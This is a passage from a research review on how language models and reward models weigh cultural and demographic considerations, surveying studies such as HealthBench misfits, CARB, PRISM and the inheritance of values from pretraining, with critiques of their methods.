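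The same models also answered questionnaires about the self, and GPT-4's answers showed no such lean. Its score for tolerance of contradiction, which psychologists associate with holistic thinking, almost matched the published norm (3.97 against 4.00 on a seven-point scale). Its score for seeing itself as independent, which goes with analytic thinking, was above the norm (5.32 against 4.73). A questionnaire alone would therefore have been misleading about which relations GPT-4 prioritizes. This supports keeping evidence on relevance separate from evidence on values, though it comes from two models that are now several generations old.

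Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, compared an American model, GPT-4o, with a Chinese one, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. They used both English and Chinese prompts, with 100 runs for each combination of model and language. Besides triads, the models described a picture of an underwater scene and rated ten possible reasons why a colleague kept arriving late. In this table, the last row is the average rating of reasons to do with the individual minus the average rating of reasons to do with the group:

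| Measure | Usual finding in people | ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational pairing in triads | Higher in East Asia | 6.04 | 8.10 |
| Background objects in a description | Higher in Japan than in the United States | 12.31 | 8.66 |
| Individual minus group causes | Higher in North America | 1.58 | 1.86 |

The models' country of origin made a difference, but not in a consistent direction. In the triad task, the American model, GPT-4o, was much more relational than the Chinese one, ERNIE, which is the reverse of the human pattern. On the other two measures, the models differed in the same direction as people do. Hu and colleagues count the ratings of causes as partly contradicting the human pattern, because ERNIE rated both individual and group causes higher than GPT-4o did. But importance weights are relative, and ERNIE gave individual causes less weight relative to group causes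 than GPT-4o did.

The language of the prompt moved the two models' triad scores in opposite directions. ERNIE's score fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese. The average for the two models barely changed, from 7.04 in English to 7.10 in Chinese, and both had the same number of runs, so GPT-4o's score must have risen from 7.30 to 8.90. GPT-4o made more relational pairings in Chinese than in English, as bilingual people tend to, and ERNIE made fewer.

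Hu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "machine culture" that belongs neither to their developers nor to their users. The results are compatible with this, and so with the possibility that a model's sense of relevance matches no human group's. But the researchers used only one prompt per task, so each result might depend heavily on that prompt's wording. They also tested only one model per country, so the 400 runs show how these two models behave but are weak evidence about American and Chinese models in general. Models from different countries may also share habits because much of their training text comes from the same web pages.

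For someone designing a reward, the description task is more informative than the triads because the model chooses which plants and animals to mention instead of being given three things to compare. But longer descriptions contain more objects, whatever the writer's culture. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why English prompts produced more background objects than Chinese ones (10.90 against 10.06), again the reverse of the human pattern. The share of a description that concerns the background would be a fairer measure.

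### When the human criteria come from somewhere else

The human criteria used to check a model's also come from particular people in particular places. Dey, S and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Beyond the Rubric* when they used HealthBench, the medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote, to test a WhatsApp chatbot called Myna Bolo. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity, developed the chatbot to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health for women from an underserved community in Mumbai.

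Of 330 single-question conversations on the subject, Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the rest. The automatic grader consistently gave the answers low marks, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two Hindi-speaking reviewers then examined the answers to find out why, and the paper describes seven cases.

When asked whether it is legal to breastfeed in public, Myna Bolo answered that no Indian law forbids it and suggested a shawl for privacy. It lost marks because the criterion required a mention of American legal protections and differences between countries. When asked what it costs to have an IUD (a contraceptive coil) fitted, the chatbot said that government hospitals do it free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees, but the criterion required American insurance cover and a price range in dollars. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended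 rohu, katla and pomfret, which are sold in Indian markets, but the rubric required species common in American markets.

In each of these cases, the criteria and the answer match on the general feature (the law, the price, the safety of the food) but differ on the specific version that earns the mark. This slant is easy to miss in a list of topics, because "mentions the cost" would look complete to a reader in Mumbai or Boston. Readers would need the detailed wording to see whose costs count.

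However, the questions don't say where the user lives, so a criterion can sensibly reward a general chatbot for saying that laws vary. Myna Bolo serves one city, so it can leave other countries out. HealthBench's purpose therefore partly explains the breastfeeding criterion, but it doesn't explain why the criterion singles out American law.

Other cases are less convincing as examples of culture. A woman who gave birth two weeks ago writes that she cries every day and wants medicine, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor, and lost marks for not naming antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs need a prescription in India. Sertraline needs one in the United States too, and a patient anywhere might want to know that effective treatment exists. In another case the user wrote only "heavy bleed 48 need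 red flags??". The chatbot read 48 as hours and the rubric treated it as an age, but the message is ambiguous and either reading is reasonable.

A better cultural example concerns a period two weeks late. The criterion required the answer to recommend a pregnancy test if the user is sexually active. The chatbot, Myna Bolo, suggested a test "if there's a chance", which gives the same advice without mentioning sex to a woman who may be unmarried. Its designers cared about the user's privacy, a feature the criterion ignored.

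Dey and colleagues don't report how many criteria misfit, and the team that chose the examples includes people from the charity that built the chatbot. The seven cases show that the problem exists, but not how much of the low score it explains. They also mix slant from the criteria writers' profession with slant from their nationality. The reviewers found that many criteria called for long, guideline-style answers, while the chatbot's users prefer short ones with clear next steps. That mismatch may have more to do with the writers being physicians than with their being American.

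The study shows why the choice of reference panel matters when auditing language models. A model that reproduced HealthBench's criteria perfectly would have 100% coverage but would still mark down the answer about the shawl.

### Reward models and ten cultures

A reward model gives a score without listing its reasons, so researchers have to infer which features it treats as relevant from what changes the score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each in its own language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. Each question has four answers, and the reward model must score the only appropriate one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

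The best reward model, China's Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 76.5% of the time. Its results ranged from 69.9% for Arabic to 83.4% for German, with English second lowest at 71.5%. The questions differ and some sets may be harder, so Thailand's higher score (79.8%) doesn't show that Qwen handles Thai culture better than the cultures of English-speaking countries. Across reward models, the questions on values were the hardest. They come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, so this part of CARB measures values rather than relevance.

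A smaller experiment within the study tested which features a finished reward model treats as relevant. The researchers took 100 questions each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and altered the answers one feature at a time. They changed the cultural content, removed the culture's name, switched the language or rephrased the sentences, then measured how much the score changed. Masked IRL's soft mask uses the same idea during training.

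Of the ten reward models tested, the best three gave scores that depended strongly on the cultural content and little on the other changes. The opposite was true of the other seven, so a wrong custom could lower an answer's score less than a change of wording. A chatbot trained with one of these seven could get a higher reward for sounding Chinese than for getting a Chinese custom right.

The researchers treat the language of the answer as a superficial feature that a good reward model should ignore, but it would probably matter to a user who asked a question in Arabic and got the answer in Spanish.

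These differences carry over to chatbots trained with the reward models. When the researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chatbot, the reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the chatbots did on other cultural tests. Scores on a general multilingual test accounted for less than 10%.

CARB is less useful for finding omitted features, because language models wrote the answers. A strong model wrote the appropriate answer from a reference text about the right culture, and models wrote the other three from references that didn't match. A reward model can therefore do well by detecting that a custom belongs to another culture. Three human annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture and agreed with more than 80% of the labels. But if Thai readers would expect a consideration that neither the references nor the models mention,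 it is missing from all four answers and can't affect the score.

The study's proposed improvement has the same limit. The researchers trained a small model to write cultural criteria before judging, which raised its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions from 62.6% to 78.8%. Training rewarded criteria that made the correct verdict more likely, whether or not local people would have written them.

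### Evidence on values: advice in ten countries

Two further studies concern values. They measure which side a model favours once someone has already told it what is at stake.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, with World Values Survey answers. The dilemmas were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India", and the models gave 840 responses across ten countries. Two other language models rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the survey answers were converted to the same scale.

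On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and +0.68 for Germany. Since the advice was more individualist than even the Germans' own answers, it doesn't simply reflect Western opinion. The exception was the dilemma about whether to challenge a manager's decision, where the models were slightly more deferential than the survey would predict.

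Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Its survey answers were the most individualist of the ten, and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. Much of the reversal has a simpler explanation. A model that gave everyone the same advice, rated 3.8, would produce gaps of about +1.9 for Nigeria, where the average survey score is 1.94, and −0.3 for Japan, where it is 4.07, without any stereotype. The same calculation gives +1.7 for India, twice the gap the study found, so the models seem to have adapted their advice there.

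The sizes of these gaps are also uncertain for other reasons. The paper uses a single survey question to represent each dilemma, for example using attitudes to divorce to represent attitudes to arranged marriage. It also gives two values for India's survey answer on working wives, 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in a table. The instructions to the two rating models named the user's country, so the models' own assumptions about that country could have affected the ratings.

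Naming the country generally made the advice more collectivist, though the estimate for Claude was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The prompt's language mattered less, and its effect had no consistent direction. When both prompts named the country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist (0.14 points each). GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. So a developer can't assume that translating a prompt will bring in the assumptions of the people who speak the language.

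None of this shows which considerations the models would have raised unprompted, because the dilemmas state them. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a job offer abroad, and the text explains that the parents need support and that the community considers it the eldest's duty to stay. Testing what a model treats as relevant would require leaving that sentence out and checking whether the model's response included a question about the parents.

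### Evidence on values: dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that covered far more languages. The researchers asked 19 models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, using 460 dilemmas machine-translated into 107 languages. They compared the models' choices with about 40 million human responses to the same kind of dilemma in the Moral Machine, an online experiment.

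The dilemmas varied six features: whether the characters were people or pets, how many there were, and their sex, age, fitness and social status. For each feature, the researchers calculated how often a model saved one side, for example the young over the old. They then measured the distance between the model's six numbers, p_m, and the human ones, p_h:

misalignment = √( Σᵢ (p_m,ᵢ − p_h,ᵢ)² ).

The score is 0 for a perfect match and √6, about 2.45, for the worst possible match. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from the human responses, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time where people were divided.

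For most models, misalignment had no significant relation to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest match to human preferences overall, had a misalignment of 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is only partly reassuring for speakers of small languages, because the number of speakers is a rough guide to how much text a model has seen, and a language can have many speakers but little text online. A model can also be equally far from human preferences in two languages but err in different directions.

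The six percentages do contain some information about relevance. If a model saves the fitter person half the time, fitness has no overall effect on its choices. Llama 3.1 70B came close to this in one group of languages that includes Hungarian and Kazakh, while in others it favoured the fit. So the same model gave a feature weight in some languages and almost none in others. (A model that answers at random would also produce 50%, so a figure like this needs checking against the other five features.)

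The researchers fixed the six features in advance, so a model could give no weight to a feature but could not add one, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

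## Demographic groups and the preferences that reward models capture

People within one profession or culture differ in age, sex, education, religion and income. Any of these might predict which features they want an AI system to reward, and sex and education do predict a few. Reward models match some groups' opinions better than others', though studies disagree about which groups. Few studies directly compare demographic groups' feature lists, so most of the evidence concerns opinions and choices.

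### What people ask for

The most useful data on people come from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Participants first rated how important various attributes of a language model's answers were to them in general. They then held about six conversations each, in which up to four of 21 models answered the opening message and the participant scored every answer on a slider. After each conversation, they rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of the best answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, give these averages for 1,396 of the participants:

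| Attribute of the answer | Importance in general (0–100) | Importance for the choice (1–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects the participant's values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Only the last attribute mattered more in choices than in general. PRISM's design probably contributed to this, because participants had to spend about two thirds of their conversations on their values or on controversial subjects and could skip attributes that didn't apply.

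PRISM also had an open question, which comes closer to a judgement of relevance: participants described in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than a quarter. Honouring elders, which was on the researchers' list of values, came up once. (The question was about chatbots, so this says little about dinner.)

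Some requests varied with demographics. After controlling for other variables, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for friendliness and care. People with a graduate degree asked for truthfulness 10.7 points more often, for prudence (such as admitting uncertainty) 11.9 points more often, and for politeness 11.2 points less often. Respondents from Germanic Europe asked for prudence 21.4 points more often, the largest difference. Age predicted requests only occasionally. The analysis did not include religion, and PRISM has no question about income.

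Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these results as exploratory. They used the same data to choose which categories to compare and to test the differences, which can make chance differences look more reliable than they are. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). The groups also overlap a great deal. Since 23% of all respondents asked for friendliness, the gap between the sexes implies that roughly 17% of men and 29% of women did, so most people in both groups did not.

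People can also use the same word for different preferences. Some respondents used "truthfulness" to mean citing sources, others to mean following expert consensus, and a few to mean stating unpopular views that they thought models suppressed.

### Whether people reward what they say matters

Kirk and colleagues had noticed that participants' general priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for particular choices. Chen and colleagues tested whether those priorities predicted the slider scores.

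For each of the seven attributes, they chose something a program could measure in the text. For "factual and informative", for example, it counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the survey had not asked about, including length. They then modelled each score as a weighted sum of the features, comparing only answers to the same message. In this model, participant i's weight on feature k is

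βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ,

where βₖ is the average weight and Sᵢₖ is how important the participant had called the matching attribute, relative to the other six. If people reward what they say they prioritise, γₖ should be positive. Averaged over the seven attributes, it was 0.09 points on the slider's 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

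Length, which the survey never mentioned, was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. PRISM instructed the models to write about 50 words, so this is a preference for longer answers among short ones.

Part of the mismatch comes from the measurements. Participants' own ratings of how factual an answer was barely followed the count of numbers and capitalised words. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how strong other participants had found each model on each attribute. With this measure, people who prioritised an attribute gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it, and the average γ rose to 0.93. So participants' stated priorities were related to the scores they gave, but they described impressions of an answer rather than anything a simple program could count.

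This complicates any survey of which features matter. A reference panel and a language model might both list "factual", but a reward that measures the feature badly could still favour answers that the panel would reject. A survey can also omit features, as this one did with length.

Concrete requests may be a better guide to people's preferences. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Chen and colleagues could establish this pattern only for length, but it suggests asking a household who should eat first, as well as whether it values respect.

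Demographics did not help predict individual choices. A general model with no information about the participant ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding participants' demographics and experience with language models lowered this by 0.55 percentage points. People differed consistently in how strongly they preferred longer answers, but half a dozen conversations were too few to estimate one person's preference well. Groups can still differ on average even when group membership predicts individual choices this poorly.

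### Which groups reward models match

Average differences between groups matter because a reward model pools many people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues simulated this pooling with PRISM's American participants by having different panels of 100 choose one language model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, all-White panels tended to choose models that suited the whole sample better but suited non-White participants worse.

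Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how well seven open reward models matched demographic groups. Most of the data came from 493 questions in American opinion polls, with responses from 60 groups. Elle had each reward model score every answer option and converted the scores to shares that add up to 1, using the exponential formula that underlies reward-model training. For options with a natural order, from "very good" to "very bad" for example, agreement with a group is the average over all questions of

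1 − D / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and D is how far the model's shares would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose a model splits evenly between the first and second of four options, and a group splits evenly between the second and third. Every share has to move one step, so D is 1 and agreement is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. In a similar comparison with PRISM's participants, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was much the same across models. People from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 were among the best matched. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

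The correlation between two models' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income, 0.80 for age, 0.67 for religion and 0.42 for education. For sex it was 0.43, which with only two groups means six of the seven models leaned the same way. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

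The measure itself may produce some of this order. A reward model that scores all the options similarly gives them nearly equal shares, which fit a divided group better than one whose members mostly agree. If people at the political extremes answer more alike than moderates do, such a model will fit them badly even if it has no political lean.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, checked for this problem by also testing whether a model's most likely answer was the group's most common one. They had 23 open-weight language models judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared the results with ratings by people of known age, sex, race and education. Most models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. They also matched college-educated raters better than those with a high-school education, the reverse of Elle's result. They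 matched men and women about equally well.

The contradiction over education may come from the two studies' different models, questions and measures. A model's answers can match a group's political opinions without matching its judgments about what is offensive. Elle's result for income also conflicts with the well-known finding that chatbots tuned on human feedback lean towards the views of richer, better-educated Americans. A developer therefore can't assume that models always match the same group best and apply one correction everywhere.

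### Naming the group in the prompt

Elle also tried steering, or prompting a model to answer as a given group would. The prompts used a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the group. All three had small effects (0.06 to 0.15, where 0.1 usually counts as small). Most reward models matched the group better without steering.

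Occhipinti and colleagues found that steering a model towards a group's view could reduce its agreement with that group. When chat-tuned models were asked to rate offensiveness as a Black person, their agreement with Black raters fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052, on a separate scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models appear to have used a stereotype about who takes offence. On average, steering moved the same models without chat tuning closer to every group, so the tuning may be responsible.

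### Weights from randomised choices

A conjoint experiment can show how much weight a group gives to each feature, which opinions and ratings of offensiveness don't show. Participants choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researchers vary at random. Randomisation balances the other attributes on average, so researchers can measure an attribute's effect by comparing how often people choose profiles with each of its values. VALUEPRISM recovered physicians' priorities from choices too, but it used fixed cases.

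In a hypothetical version of the meal example, households choose between pairs of robots whose route, noise and serving order vary at random. They choose a robot that serves the eldest first 62% of the time it appears, and one that serves the nearest guest first 38% of the time. The average marginal component effect of serving order is the difference, 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Calculating this separately for each age group or religion would show whether the groups weight the attributes differently. As with the self-driving car dilemmas, though, the experiment covers only attributes that the researchers chose.

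Using language models to simulate the households would be cheaper. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested this idea on six published studies of topics including immigration, housing and climate agreements. Five models replaced the participants. Each synthetic respondent had a real participant's demographic details and received the same profiles.

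All five models came close to the human results on single attributes, measured by how often each value appeared in the chosen profiles. They did worse on whole combinations of attributes, where every model failed in three of the six studies. None reproduced individuals' choices to the required standard in any study that allowed the test. (The standard ignored the fact that people might not repeat their own choices either.)

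The success on single attributes is weaker evidence than it sounds. One criterion required a Hellinger distance below 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. If the synthetic households in the meal example chose "eldest first" 38% of the time instead of 62%, the distance would be only 0.17, so they would meet this criterion despite having the opposite preference. The other criterion, a correlation across all the attribute values, is also easy to meet when some attributes have many more values than others, because nobody can choose a value often if it rarely appears.

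The estimated effects are more informative. The models usually got the direction right, but their errors in size often exceeded 0.05, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. Estimates for subgroups, which a developer would need to learn what older or more religious people prioritise, were less accurate than the overall ones. Results also varied more between models than sampling error would explain. Hung and colleagues deliberately used cheaper models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do better. But the models may have seen the published results during training, which would have made the task easier.

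*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimated how far a language model's scores for job candidates depended on characteristics such as experience, skills and price, and whether those weights changed with the candidate's gender, ethnic origin or education. The weights did change, but the changes were smaller than the main effects of the characteristics. For example, the model applied no baseline penalty to European women but weighed their characteristics differently. The study compared demographic groups of candidates, not of people who might choose the criteria, so it does not show whether the model's weights are closer to those that women or men, or older or younger recruiters, would choose.

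## Where the model's assumptions come from

When a language model leaves serving order off its list, the omission could have several sources. The text the model learned from may seldom mention the custom. The people or AI systems that rated its answers during training may never have rewarded it for mentioning the custom. The developer's prompt may have emphasized spills and noise. Or the model may have a habit that matches no human group, such as listing whatever is easiest to measure. The list would look the same in all four cases, so researchers can't identify the source by comparing it with people's lists. To do that, they have to vary one source while holding the others constant.

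Most experiments of this kind trace a model's values and opinions rather than which features it lists as relevant. They show where a slant can enter a model, but not how often slants in its judgements about relevance enter the same way.

### The text used in pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. To build a reward model, they usually take an existing language model and train it further on people's comparisons of answers, so the reward model starts with what the language model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this remains in reward models built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

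Exhaustive token search starts with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word. The program adds each token in the reward model's vocabulary to the question as an answer, has the model score it, and sorts the scores. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. In earlier work with ten reward models, the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variation among their rankings. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

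For the 2026 study, the researchers used a dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. The difference was moderate, and communion words outnumbered agency words at the top of both groups' rankings. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

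The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves gave to these words, including in versions that had only gone through pretraining. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families across all the tokens they share. This comparison relies on a result from reinforcement learning. If training rewards a model but penalises it for straying from its starting point, the best possible outcome is

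π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after training, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

The difference between any two models' log-probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody trained either from the other. In practice, this difference exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

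score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the two models. A token that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.63. One that rises from a trillionth to a hundred-millionth has a much larger difference in logarithms but scores almost nothing.

For the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

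The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, more data reduced the gap, and the two became close at roughly 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model that leans even more strongly towards communion, still differed from the others with that much data. Reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

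Meta and Google had already given the models in this experiment some training after pretraining, which could have contributed to the gap. The evidence that pretraining is the source comes from the versions without that later training, and the study doesn't identify which texts made the difference. Still, two developers who buy identical ratings can end up with different rewards because they started from different models.

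Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, many of which let an irrelevant detail change the answer. For example, a model might choose a higher budget allocation because the question happened to mention 74%. The researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with answers. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. The grouping was weak either way, at 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instructions on a measure where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the text they were pretrained on may not explain the whole difference. However, the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

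### Examples and feedback after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers and then on comparisons or rewards. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's opinions can change quickly at this stage. The researchers trained the same base models on two popular sets of examples, WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. They tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics. With WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38 within about the first tenth of this training. With Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the difference. The neutrality probably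 came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

Training on comparisons usually changed these stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to take similar positions. One method, however, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, training on its comparisons could change the models' stances too.

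In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They took poll questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans, and trained models on 11 mixtures in which one group's share of the answers ranged from none to all. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further towards the more common side than the data did. On questions not covered in training, they moved in the same direction but less far. Having the models reason before answering brought their lean closer to the proportions in the data.

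These results are compatible with the evidence for pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same opinions they tested, whereas the Llama and Gemma experiment used general ratings of chatbot answers, few of which can have involved love or freedom. On the subjects it covers, feedback may override what a model learned in pretraining, but it may change less elsewhere. If so, how a model treats a feature that raters never had reason to think about, such as who eats first, would depend mainly on pretraining. None of these experiments tested this possibility on lists of features.

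### Country of origin and the prompt

If a model's values came mainly from its developer's country, Chinese models should answer surveys more like Chinese people than American models do. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models from each country. The first was a 36-item questionnaire on moral foundations such as care, loyalty and purity, which about 500 people in each country had answered. The second was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable, which more than 2,000 people in each country had answered.

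The researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings to average zero, then measured how closely the pattern of a model's ratings followed each person's. After this rescaling, their measure equals an ordinary correlation, so it compares which items someone rates above others and ignores a general tendency to rate high or low.

Both American and Chinese models were closer to the American respondents on both surveys. On the World Values questions, similarity was 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. This analysis excludes five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, because they persistently refused some questions. On the moral questionnaire, the models' country made no detectable difference in the main analysis.

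Part of the models' lean towards Americans on the moral questionnaire may come from how the human respondents answered. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents, perhaps because the Americans answered more alike. But all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the average Chinese answers did.

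On the World Values questions, prompting in a respondent's own language raised the similarity by only 0.04, about as much as telling the model that it had the respondent's nationality. So translating a prompt into Chinese makes a model answer a little more like Chinese people, but its answers are still closer to those of Americans.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, because companies don't publish their training data. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on American models' answers. A third possible cause is that developers commonly train models to be harmless, which alone could produce high ratings for care. American respondents and models both rated care highly, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. The questions about care account for about a third of the gap on the moral questionnaire.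 If harmlessness training explains the models' ratings, they match Americans on these questions without having learned the answers from them.

When a model lists criteria, the prompt's content can matter as much as its language, as when the model restates the prompt. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models for criteria to judge dialogue, news summaries, biomedical summaries and helpful answers. Using their GER-Eval framework, they gave the models a task description alone, with sample inputs, or with good and bad answers. Adding good and bad answers raised the share of Llama's criteria that matched a human criterion from 73% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%. Each figure comes from only about 20 criteria, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little. The share also doesn't measure how many of the human criteria a model covered, since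 a model that listed only "fluency" could score 100%.

### Habits of particular models

GER-Eval also tested whether models understand one another's criteria. For dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama both listed relevance, engagement and coherence, but only GPT-4o listed creativity, depth, politeness and humour, and only Llama listed fluency and contextual understanding. A reward built from GPT-4o's list would therefore favour humorous replies, while one built from Llama's would not.

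The researchers had all five models score the same texts with each list of criteria. On a scale where 1 means full agreement between the models and 0 means none, agreement on Llama's dialogue criteria ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. On GPT-4o's, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 on all 14 criteria. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", consistent within the model but poorly understood by other models.

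The evidence for separate dialects is weaker than that for different lists. On biomedical summaries, the models' scores also correlated poorly with those of human experts (0.30 at best), so the models may simply have lacked the knowledge to judge. Models were no more consistent when they used their own criteria than when they used human ones. When the researchers added scored examples to the prompt, the scores agreed with those given without examples 69% of the time on average for the models' own criteria and 71% for human criteria.

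An older study found a habit in the features themselves. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, gave four models descriptions of 27 datasets and asked them to create new columns that would improve predictions. The models could choose from a fixed list of operations, such as multiplying two columns or ranking values within a group. The researchers compared their choices with those of OpenFE, a program that searches through the possible new columns and keeps the most useful ones:

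| | Most frequent operation | Its share | Operations needed to reach 90% of choices | Average change in predictive performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | Rank within a group | 13.4% | 10 | +0.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Multiply | 32.3% | 5 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Divide | 26.9% | 7 | −1.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average within a group | 19.0% | 10 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | Average within a group | 21.1% | 10 | +0.16% |

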